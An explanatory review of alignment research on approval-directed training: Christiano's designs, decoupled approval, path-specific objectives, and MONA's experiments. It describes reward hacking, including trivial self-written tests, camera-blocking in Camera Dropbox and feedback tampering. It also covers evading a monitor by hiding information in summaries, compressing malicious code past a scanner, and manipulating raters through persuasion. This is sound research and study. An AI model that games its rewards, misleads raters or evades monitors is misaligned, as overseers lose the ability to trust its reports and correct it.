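The penalty for drift in RLHF gives similar protection, which weakens as $\beta$ gets smaller. Among Christiano's act-based designs, Carey's objection applies least to the imitator, because it tries to do what a person would tell it to do and doesn't search for the action with the highest approval.

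### Learning approval from examples

Carey's objection would apply even if Arthur couldn't affect Hugh. When Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from ratings that Hugh actually enters, its actions can also affect those ratings. Christiano describes such a version on Arbital. At each time step $T$, Arthur takes the action $a$ with the highest expected value of $\text{approval}_T(a)$ and then records what it observes. Hugh can at any time rate any action for any past moment, including actions that Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates its model on these ratings.

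Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts to maximise total future reward. Both would eventually learn that the number they maximise is whatever a person types in later. But Arthur, he writes, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it acts only on its prediction of what Hugh will say. He adds that this prediction depends on Arthur's predictions about itself, "since what Hugh does in the future depends on what Arthur does now".

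The bracketed remark is important. For example, Arthur might choose between an honest report and a slick pitch that persuades Hugh to approve of slick pitches. In this made-up example, Hugh would rate the report 0.8 and the pitch 0.1 if unpersuaded, but 0.5 and 0.9 if persuaded. If Arthur predicts each rating on the assumption that it has taken that action, it predicts 0.8 for the report and 0.9 for the pitch. Arthur then chooses the pitch because of its effect on Hugh.

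Arthur could instead forecast its own behaviour once and use that forecast to predict Hugh's ratings of both actions. If it thinks it will make the pitch with probability $p$, the report's expected rating is $0.8 - 0.3p$ and the pitch's is $0.1 + 0.8p$.

| Arthur's forecast that it will make the pitch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rating of the report | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
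| Expected rating of the pitch | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Arthur chooses the pitch once $p$ exceeds about 0.64. Its expectation is self-fulfilling whether it expects to give the honest report or make the pitch, and nothing in the rule favours honesty.

Christiano's claim does hold for manipulation across time steps. Arthur maximises only the current step's approval, so it won't accept a worse rating now to make Hugh more generous tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues later formalised this idea in *MONA*. Christiano thought the learned version "quite a lot better than AIXI" but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

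### Actions that distort judgment on sight

Christiano makes a more direct concession in *Abstract approval-direction*. He would prefer to train an agent on ratings from real people, who might spend about a week working with AI assistants on each judgment. He acknowledges on Arbital that a system that cares about a reward signal has an incentive to manipulate it. With approval-direction, he says, that incentive operates only when a human is shown the action, not when the system carries it out. Even then, optimisation will favour actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as the person sees them. He notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

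How much the concession matters depends on whether the rater can see an action without undergoing it. If a robot proposes to drug Hugh, he reads the proposal while sober and rejects it. A chatbot's reply affects the world mostly by being read, so seeing it is nearly the same as undergoing it. By the time a user rates the false reassurance about the laptop, it has already reassured them. The protection Christiano describes therefore works for robots but is of little use for the systems that RLHF usually trains.

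*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* discusses the optimistic version of the argument, which Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, gave in 2018. An agent that tries to get a high evaluation from a human in the future has a reason to brainwash that human. An agent that has the *current* human evaluate its plans does not, because the current human hasn't been brainwashed and gives a plan to brainwash them a low score.

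The post gives the human example of Alex, who admires someone for prizing honesty. Alex could impress his idol by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But the idol, as Alex imagines him now, is appalled by the plan, so Alex is reluctant to carry it out. According to the post, he might still do so if other motives outweighed his reluctance. A commenter raises the harder problem that nothing corrects the imagined idol if his approval drifts away from what is actually good.

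Demski's argument covers plans that change the overseer when the agent carries them out, but not plans whose descriptions mislead the current overseer, which is the case Christiano concedes.

### Approval of the steps inside

Christiano also has a possible answer to that case, which is to apply approval to the agent's internal decisions. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run. If it runs a calculation because that will help it predict well, it is pursuing a goal internally. Christiano suggests on Arbital that Arthur should instead run the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it.

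An agent that simply maximised Hugh's approval might find actions that he rates highly only because he misunderstands them. An internally approval-directed Arthur wouldn't look for such actions, because some part of Arthur would have to take a step such as "search for chess positions that Hugh misjudges". Hugh would rate that step badly, even though its result would fool him.

*Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two ways to score an agent's internal decisions. In one, the agent scores each decision by the approval that its final action will get. In the other, each decision has its own approval function. Christiano prefers the second where it is feasible, but says on Arbital that even the first "doesn't really seem problematic". The choice is crucial for manipulation, though, because under the first scheme, searching for Hugh's errors scores well whenever it leads to an action he overrates.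 Only the second scheme lets Hugh object to the search itself.

The second scheme is also harder to build. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final output to adjust the internal weights. Christiano sees this as a crude way of approximating approval for internal steps, and he warns that if it is too crude, developers may end up with the first scheme unintentionally. Checking whether Hugh approves of a calculation also takes more calculation, which creates a regress. Christiano answers that at the lowest level a program just follows its instructions, as it would in a goal-directed machine. Hugh can also misjudge an internal step as easily as a final action, perhaps more easily, because he has to understand what the step is for.

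### Does Arthur attack its grader?

Without that internal check, Arthur searches for whatever gets the highest predicted rating from Hugh. Critics on AI alignment forums argue that such a search targets the grader. It favors good chess or honest advice only as a way to get a high rating, and it ranks a trick above them if the trick would get a higher one. Making Hugh hypothetical doesn't help, because Arthur can look for actions that would fool a hypothetical Hugh.

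Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects similar doubts, including the complaint that approval-maximisation is "still taking the action that argmaxes some score". One comes from Christiano himself, who says in his essay on act-based agents that it isn't entirely clear how they differ from traditional rational agents.

Some of the critics accept that the danger depends on how many actions there are and how much each can express. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, and a move can't present Hugh with an argument the way three paragraphs of English can. With only ten choices for each word, a 300-word text would have $10^{300}$ possible versions, and Hugh would have to judge all of them soundly enough that no bad one received his highest rating.

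Defenders of approval-direction reply that every planner has this problem. A program whose goal is to win at chess has to choose moves by an internal estimate of its chances, and an odd enough position can make that estimate wrong. They think safety depends on how well the evaluator notices tricks. A predicted Hugh who has time to reflect could mark down any plan that looks designed to deceive him.

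The critics answer that a program that values the estimate has a reason to seek out positions that the estimate rates too highly, while a program that values winning does not, because the error would make it lose the game. The defenders accept that this difference would matter but ask how training would produce a program that values winning instead of one that values the estimate. They also say they haven't seen a definition that separates approval-directed agents from ordinary planners.

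The critics' argument is strongest against the rule as Christiano first wrote it, which has Arthur choose the highest-rated of all available actions. If a weaker program proposed ten moves and Hugh judged only those, Arthur would have far fewer chances to find one that fools Hugh, but would also miss the queen sacrifice whenever the weaker program failed to propose it.

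## Predicted, idealised and decoupled approval

An ordinary rating rewards an output for influencing the rater, because the rater reads the output before rating it. To get the rater's judgment without this reward, a designer could use a prediction of the rating, or the rating someone would give after much longer thought. In one later proposal, the rater judges a different action from the one the system carries out. Another excludes any effect the output has through the rater's beliefs.

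### A prediction in place of the rater

A predicted rating comes from a model trained on people's earlier ratings, and those people never see the new output. But as with the frozen reward model, a confident falsehood can still get the highest score.

A causal influence diagram can hide this because the diagram no longer has a path through the user's belief. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that an incentive to control one variable can produce the same decisions as an incentive to control another. A system with an incentive to raise the predicted rating picks the same false reply as one with an incentive to change the user's mind.

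*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a way to draw the missing connection. Its diagrams add a node for each variable's mechanism, the rule by which the variable responds to its causes. The test is whether the system's policy would change if that rule changed and the system could adapt. For a recommender that optimises a model of its user, a path runs from the rule by which people react, through the model, to the policy. If laptop users stopped trusting a confident tone and developers refitted the predictor to their new ratings, the highest-scoring reply would change, even though no reply had influenced anyone during training.

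A design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, goes further and removes people's reactions from the score. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. With some small probability, its answer goes to an automated checker instead of a person, and the checker rewards it for being correct. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing, its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

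$$R' = I_E R$$

where $R$ is the checker's score and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people will see it. Persuading a reader earns nothing, because any answer that reaches a reader has already received its zero. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the design as two copies of the world, where only the copy in which nobody reads the answer affects the reward. The oracle therefore has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies either.

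For the laptop question, the checker could install the program and see whether it runs. This works because it tests correctness instead of approval. There is no similar test for a letter of condolence, so the checker would have to predict what people would think of it, and a letter that manipulates its readers could score just as well even while it is hidden from them. The design also fails if the oracle can manipulate the checker.

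Another problem is that a predictor built for one person captures only that person's judgment at the time of training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a model of Charlie's current preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later.

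Freezing the judge doesn't stop the system from changing the person, either. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises the original Derek's ratings pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although the new Derek would rate every further step at −10. Retraining the predictor may not help, because a person the system has already changed may ask to stay that way.

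### A rater with more time

A predictor reproduces the errors of the rater it predicts, so one might choose a better rater, such as Christiano's hypothetical Hugh, who considers each action at length. Hugh considers the output only within the thought experiment, unless developers have real people carry out that reflection.

In the laptop example, giving the rater more time helps a lot. Suppose a rater with a free afternoon checks the specification with probability 0.95. By the earlier formulas, the true reply scores 4.9 and the false one 1.2. A tone that doubled the chance of not checking would raise the false reply's score only to 1.4, so the incentive to persuade remains but is too weak to change which reply scores higher. Reflection gives less protection when the rater has nothing to look up. A rater who spends a week with a long, skilful argument for a political position has more time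 to find its flaws, but also more time to be persuaded by it.

Christiano acknowledges on Arbital that someone has to define both the overseer and the reflection. He calls defining the reflection a "tricky philosophical problem", because it means starting from an actual, fallible person and working out what they would conclude without their mistakes. He prefers training on the ratings of real people, which avoids the need for that definition.

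Reflection can also change the person. In his first essay on Arbital, Christiano writes that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. He is less worried about "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". A short reflection is a sensible compromise, since a long one may end with a judge whose values the original rater wouldn't recognise, but it leaves more errors for a search to exploit.

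Extra time also won't correct a rater who is wrong about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a direct road along the edge of a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better only if the car can follow it precisely. A rater who assumes flawless driving will prefer that road, and may train a car that steers imprecisely to take it. In a human study, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. In synthetic experiments, performance was usually highest when the rater's beliefs were closest to a theoretical ideal the paper derives. An idealised rater therefore needs the right beliefs about the system as well as the task.

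The mathematics also doesn't identify the right judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* imagines Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a believer. Most people would trust the original Bob. But the paper points out that the same numbers also fit a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. Someone has to make a moral decision about which Bob counts as the one who has reflected.

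### Rating an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a system that can interfere with its own feedback, for instance by pressing a button that adds points to its score. In their method, the rater judges a *query*, an action drawn separately from the one the system carries out. Each round of training has four steps:

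1. In state $s$, the policy $\pi$ draws an action $a$ and, independently, a query $k$.
2. The system carries out $a$, which may corrupt the feedback.
3. The rater gives approval $\delta(s,k)$ for the query, and the system receives a possibly corrupted version, $\tilde d$.
4. Training adjusts the policy's parameters by $\alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, so a higher score makes the query more likely in future.

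Ordinary training on approval is the same except that $k$ is always $a$. Suppose the system can do its work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, the button gets 10 and the work gets 1. If the policy instead chooses each action half the time and the rater judges a separate query, the button adds an average of 5 points to the score for either query. Work then gets 6 and the button gets 5, the same one-point difference as without tampering.

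The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query, so that $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $s'$ is the state after the system acts. Because the system draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the corruption's expected contribution to training is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = 0$$

The second factor is zero because probabilities always sum to one, so adding a constant to every score favours no query. The method also assumes that the rater's approval is accurate to begin with. *MONA* (Farquhar et al.) describes decoupled approval as similar to its own approach but with stronger assumptions.

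Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game where an avatar collects apples. The game stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the avatar tampered with the feedback in 78% of episodes. Training on approval of the action taken, one step at a time, cut this to 18%, and decoupling cut it to 6%, the same as for a system that couldn't reach its feedback. In a second version with a different learning algorithm, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a network trained on the game's true rewards, so the experiments tested tampering with a score, not how a human rater would respond.

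A chatbot can influence a rater without touching the score at all. To rate a query, the rater has to read it, and here the query is the reply. In the laptop example, a confident tone raised the false reply's rating by 1.2 points. That bonus belongs to the query itself, so write it as $c_k$ instead of $c_{s'}$. Its contribution is now

$$\mathbb{E}[c_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c_k]$$

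which pushes the policy towards replies with a larger bonus, exactly as ordinary training would. Drawing a second reply and sending it to somebody else makes no difference.

Some persuasion falls between these cases. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if carrying it out raises the feedback for queries about that same action, which breaks their assumption. One example is the slick pitch that persuades Hugh to approve of slick pitches. In ordinary training, Hugh always rates the pitch after hearing it, so it beats the honest report. With decoupling, the chance that he has heard the pitch when he gives a rating is the chance that the policy makes it. The expected ratings are then the same as when Arthur forecast its own behaviour. Training favours the report if the policy makes the pitch less than about 64% of the time, and favours the pitch if the policy makes it more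 often than that. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their guarantee survives in some form when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

### Leaving out effects that pass through belief

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, deal with influence more directly. The designer first decides which variables are delicate, such as a user's beliefs, and chooses a default action $\bar a$. The system's action $a$ then gets the score

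$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the system did $a$ and then followed policy $\pi$, but the delicate variables $Z$ behaved as though the system had done $\bar a$. Under this criterion, the rater has the beliefs they would have had after the default output.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns 1 and taking the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and scores every action as though the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

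The same treatment fails for advice. Suppose the designer marks the laptop user's belief as delicate. Almost everything in the reply that affects its rating does so through that belief, so the true and false replies both get the rating the user would have given after the default reply. Only features that affect the rating directly, such as spelling and layout, still make a difference. The system therefore loses its incentive to inform the user as well as its incentive to mislead them.

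It works better to treat only the decision to check as delicate. If users check half the time after the default reply, the true reply then scores 4.0 and the false one 3.0, whatever their tone. Developers could approximate this by tossing a coin to decide whether each rater sees the specification. However, the true reply would get no credit for adding a helpful link, and a check could still miss a misleading omission. If the default checking rate were below one third, the false reply would again score higher.

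The choice of variables is therefore crucial, and Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision. They also point out that beliefs are hard to observe and that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish how much of an effect ran through a given path. In their simulated recommender system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

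Other proposals permit some influence but try to limit it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers allowing a policy only if every version of the person that could result prefers it to the system doing nothing. This rule would allow some teaching, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses people's preferences about how their own wants and beliefs may change, called meta-preferences, to limit how far a system can shift them. This suits an adviser better, since a user could welcome correction and refuse pressure, but the system can influence meta-preferences too.

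A simple cap on an adviser's influence may not be enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between a hard, valuable task and an easy one. It assumes that someone who relies on the adviser approves of a given answer more than they otherwise would. This gives the adviser an incentive to cultivate reliance, and a cap doesn't remove that incentive if reliance can still grow under it.

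In the table, the predictor is frozen, and both reflective and path-specific approval use ratings given without hindsight. Reflective approval isn't local in input because a rater with more time can look things up, and the score then depends on what they find.

| Version | Whose judgment counts | Local in input | Local in time | Local in incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Past raters, as the predictor learnt them | yes | yes | yes, unless the system can tamper with the predictor |
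| Reflective | The rater after long thought | no | yes | only if no real person reads the output before the score is set |
| Decoupled | The rater, judging a separate query | no | yes | no, because reading the query can sway the rater |
| Path-specific | The rater as the default output would have left them | no | yes | only for the variables marked as delicate |

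## Approval optimised one step at a time

An AI agent working through a long task may be rated dozens of times, and an early action can make later ratings easier to earn. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, removes the reward for doing this by training each step only on its own score. The approval is non-myopic because the score includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can therefore still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

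### Two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for a policy whose action $a_i$ at step $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(s_i,a_i) + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j) \Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the state the agent faces at step $i$, $r$ is the reward for taking an action in a state, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The expectation averages over what the environment and the agent might do next. MONA drops the sum and maximises only

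$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward, often zero until the task is finished, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Both methods can produce foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning it comes from the rewards the agent goes on to collect, including by routes nobody anticipated. In MONA it comes from the overseer's forecast.

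The laptop example shows the difference if the conversation has two messages and the user rates each one. The adviser can open by asking which laptop it is, which the user rates 3.8, or by telling the user not to bother looking anything up, which the user rates 3.7. The discouraging message lowers the chance that the user will check the specification from 0.5 to 0.2. By the earlier formulas, the totals are:

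| Opening message | Followed by the true reply | Followed by the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which laptop it is | 3.8 + 4.0 = 7.8 | 3.8 + 3.0 = 6.8 |
| Discourages checking | 3.7 + 3.4 = 7.1 | 3.7 + 4.2 = 7.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 1$ favours the bottom right cell, where the adviser discourages checking and then gives the false answer. Under MONA, the adviser asks about the laptop, because that first step scores 3.8 and discouraging checking scores 3.7. The true reply then scores 4.0 against 3.0 for the false one. This works even if the user doesn't see through the trick, as long as they like its first step slightly less.

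Farquhar and colleagues call a strategy like this multi-step reward hacking. The strategy is undesired, earns a high total reward, and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

They give the example of a hypothetical agent that earns money by using a computer and discovers that it can send malicious code. If a scanner penalised it for this, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to compress the code until the scanner missed it. They argue that MONA would not, because compressing the code doesn't make a step look more useful, even to an overseer who has never thought about compression.

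### What the theorem removes

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper states the result in terms of control incentives. In its diagram, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ produces. When an ordinary agent chooses $a_i$, it has a control incentive over every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$. A MONA agent has a control incentive over only $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

The proof uses the path test from *Agent Incentives*. For an ordinary agent, the path

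$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

connects the action to each later reward, and all of those rewards count towards what the agent maximises. For a MONA agent they don't count, so no path through a later state reaches anything that does. The path $a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i$ remains, and with it the incentive to mislead the rater about how an action will turn out.

The theorem requires that approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. The overseer may think for weeks or commission research, but may not carry out the action and look at the result. Hacking returned in an experiment where approval did depend on outcomes.

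Removing an incentive also doesn't rule out the behaviour. If the user rated the discouraging message 3.9 instead of 3.7, MONA would choose it for that rating alone, and would then choose the false reply at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can set up a hack "by accident" in this way, but consider it much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because an agent is unlikely to find a long scheme that looks good but isn't by luck. That is plausible for blocking a sensor or hiding malicious code, but less reassuring for advice, since people may well enjoy hearing that they needn't check.

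### Writing tests for one's own code

In the test-driven development experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a short programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, then wrote code to pass them. The task stands in for larger projects where developers can't check the work directly and rely on the AI to help specify what counts as correct.

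The researchers cleaned a public set of basic Python exercises and extended it to 1,149 problems, keeping 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such exercises, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests. Each test got 1 point if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The scoring rules didn't include whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's main score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

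The researchers did ten training runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores for both. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the way the agent had written the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was gaming the scores. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that always returned a constant. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

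The weights help to explain why an agent would repeat easy tests. Suppose that repeating one lowers the agent's test score by 0.3 but lets its code pass 20% more of the tests. In ordinary training, the weighted loss is 0.03 and the gain is 0.2, so the repetition increases the total reward. Under MONA, only the loss affects the update to the test-writing step.

But the rater needs a reason to mark that step down. In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, Filan (2025) pointed out that ten copies of a correct test are all correct, so a rater who cared only about correctness wouldn't penalise them. Lindner thought the model that scored the tests probably gave somewhat higher scores to fuller ones, although its instructions didn't ask for this. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests, but the team hadn't run a version that rewarded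 correctness alone. He considered the rater realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd.

The ordinary agents had the same rater and still hacked the reward, so the rater's preferences were not enough without myopia. Myopia removed the reward for easy tests, but a preference for good tests had to come from the rater or from the model's existing habits.

MONA did not prevent cheating within the second step. In some runs, the agent wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The deduction for long code removed any reward advantage from doing this. The same deduction probably strengthened the ordinary agent's tendency to write trivial tests, because returning a list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it.

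In a separate experiment on loan applications, a model given ordinary training learned to evade a monitor by hiding forbidden information in its summaries, but a model trained with MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a simple game for studying longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

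The approval in this game came from a policy that already did the task properly. For each position, the researchers calculated how well that policy would do from there and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward (the horizon), from 1, which is MONA, to the full episode, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

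With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very noisy approval, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval.

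In a modified version, blocking the camera took up to three boxes, and the more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could safely be. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack needed, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, to test whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering that trick. With MONA, the agent still learned to push in a single box.

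Few real overseers could give approval this good, because it came from a policy that already knew how to do the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learnt from examples. DeepMind's released data confirmed the original contrast. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

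The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it much. The absence of hacking is therefore poor evidence that learnt approval is safe.

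### What counts as a step

MONA protects against plans that span several steps, so its protection depends on where one step ends. In the two-message conversation, each message was a step. Suppose instead that the user gave one rating at the end and training treated the whole conversation as one step. The adviser could then discourage the user from checking and give the false answer within the same step. This would be a single-step hack, and MONA would train the adviser to do it.

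A step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. Lindner told Filan that developers could let an agent work for about an hour and then judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Replying to readers of the MONA blog post, an author suggested that a computer-using agent's step might contain a hundred actions as small as clicking a button. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. According to the paper, this may be a severe limit for a strongly superhuman system, and nobody knows how short the step would have to be.

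Farquhar and colleagues think single-step hacks are less dangerous than multi-step ones for two main reasons. First, a single step offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Second, a series of steps can lead to situations unlike any people have experienced, where their judgment is least reliable.

Smaller steps also give the overseer a chance to correct mistakes. One reader worried that MONA would produce actions that looked good to a judge but accomplished nothing. An author replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back, and after that, clicking the booking link. The agent would be a little inefficient but still useful.

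These arguments work less well when the action is a message to the rater. A single reply can contain a whole argument, so it can change the reader's beliefs in one step. Someone persuaded by the false reassurance also won't ask the adviser to go back. Filan similarly thought that a sycophantic model might need very little time to corrupt its overseer's judgment.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy and needs to be combined with other methods. Lindner described current RLHF as already roughly MONA, because developers usually train a model on one reply at a time. MONA therefore changes nothing when a user asks one question and gets one answer, and the confident false reply still gets more approval than the plain true one.

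### Raters who remember

The theorem's diagram covers only one episode, but a rater who rates hundreds of conversations carries habits from one to the next. If confident replies gradually lead raters to see caution as evasive, they will rate later cautious replies lower. When a learning system changes the data it later encounters, researchers call it auto-induced distributional shift.

Myopic training gives a reply no credit for changing the next conversation's ratings, so it creates no incentive to change them. But a reply can still change raters' standards as a side effect. When developers collect new ratings and refit the reward model, training favours replies that suit the changed standards, and those replies can change the standards further.

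Developers can also reward this influence without meaning to. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot for six months, each with its own users, and keeps the one with the higher final rating. Both start at 4.0. One version flatters its users, who become more generous raters, and its rating rises to 4.3, so the company keeps it. The company has rewarded that version for changing its users, even though no training step did. If both versions had served the same users, the extra generosity would have raised both ratings and given neither an advantage. Selection between systems may therefore not be myopic, even if each training step is.

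### Can a myopic agent still plan?

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against relying on myopic training. In one of Ngo's examples, as Filan retells it, an AI has to write a book, and a rater judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the AI is working towards propaganda in favour of AI, the rater may overlook this, or may notice only that the book would sell well, and approve the paragraph. The AI can therefore earn approval for starting a plan that will turn out badly.

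Lindner accepted that a policy like this could be optimal even under myopic training. He thought training was unlikely to produce it, because the argument begins with a model that already plans ahead and intends to deceive. Training makes small changes to an existing model, and he expected the early moves of a bad plan to look strange to the overseer and score lower than sensible ones.

Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story that needs no planner. An AI makes chemicals, and one happens to be mildly toxic in a way that makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it and giving a thumbs-up, concludes that the outcome must be good, and gives a thumbs-up now. Each slightly more toxic chemical then scores a little higher. Lindner agreed that the method would fail in this story, because the overseer was letting a predicted reward influence present approval.

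Lindner and Filan worked out that the danger arises when an overseer can tell that a plan will get a good result but not how. An overseer who foresees nothing won't reward the setup, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous case was uncommon, although he agreed that it could happen if approval came from a prediction market. Filan suggested that it could also happen when an AI sets up a company or another program to pursue a target, because the overseer might correctly expect it to meet the target without being able to predict its methods. Such delegation is common, so the dangerous case may not be rare.

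A different worry is that a model trained with MONA might still pursue goals that extend beyond a single step. Language models can write coherent paragraphs although their basic training only requires them to predict the next word, so training on short steps can produce behaviour that extends well beyond them. By the time MONA trains it, a model might also have acquired goals that differ from its reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it could then reason about its situation and choose a step that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA's reward doesn't encourage this, but they concede that the kind of agent that does well in training might also reason this way. They call the concern reasonable and trace it largely to Ngo's argument. The theorem doesn't resolve this concern, because it describes what the training objective rewards, not what goals the trained model has.

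### The cost in performance

MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximise the total. This can be an improvement when the measure is faulty, as it was in the coding experiment, but with a sound measure MONA may miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant, and according to the paper, MONA would have struggled to learn it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. In the video of the match, Lee and the commentators take the move seriously once they see it. He thought a top player might have approved it in advance, though a good amateur would not. Other moves discovered by Go programs make sense to people only after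 about ten more moves of play.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert, measured by the reward, from every state. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. Lindner expected larger gains in practice than this guarantees, because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He said he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

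The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to produce much more realistic demonstrations than it did. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how far it could surpass that player, which Lindner called a great idea for an experiment.

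## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead raters

MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead a rater within a single reply, and researchers have trained models on approval to see whether the models learn to do this. The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used models far smaller than today's. Critics have since cast doubt on one of these experiments.

### More approval without more correct answers

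Wen and colleagues trained two language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve coding problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem.

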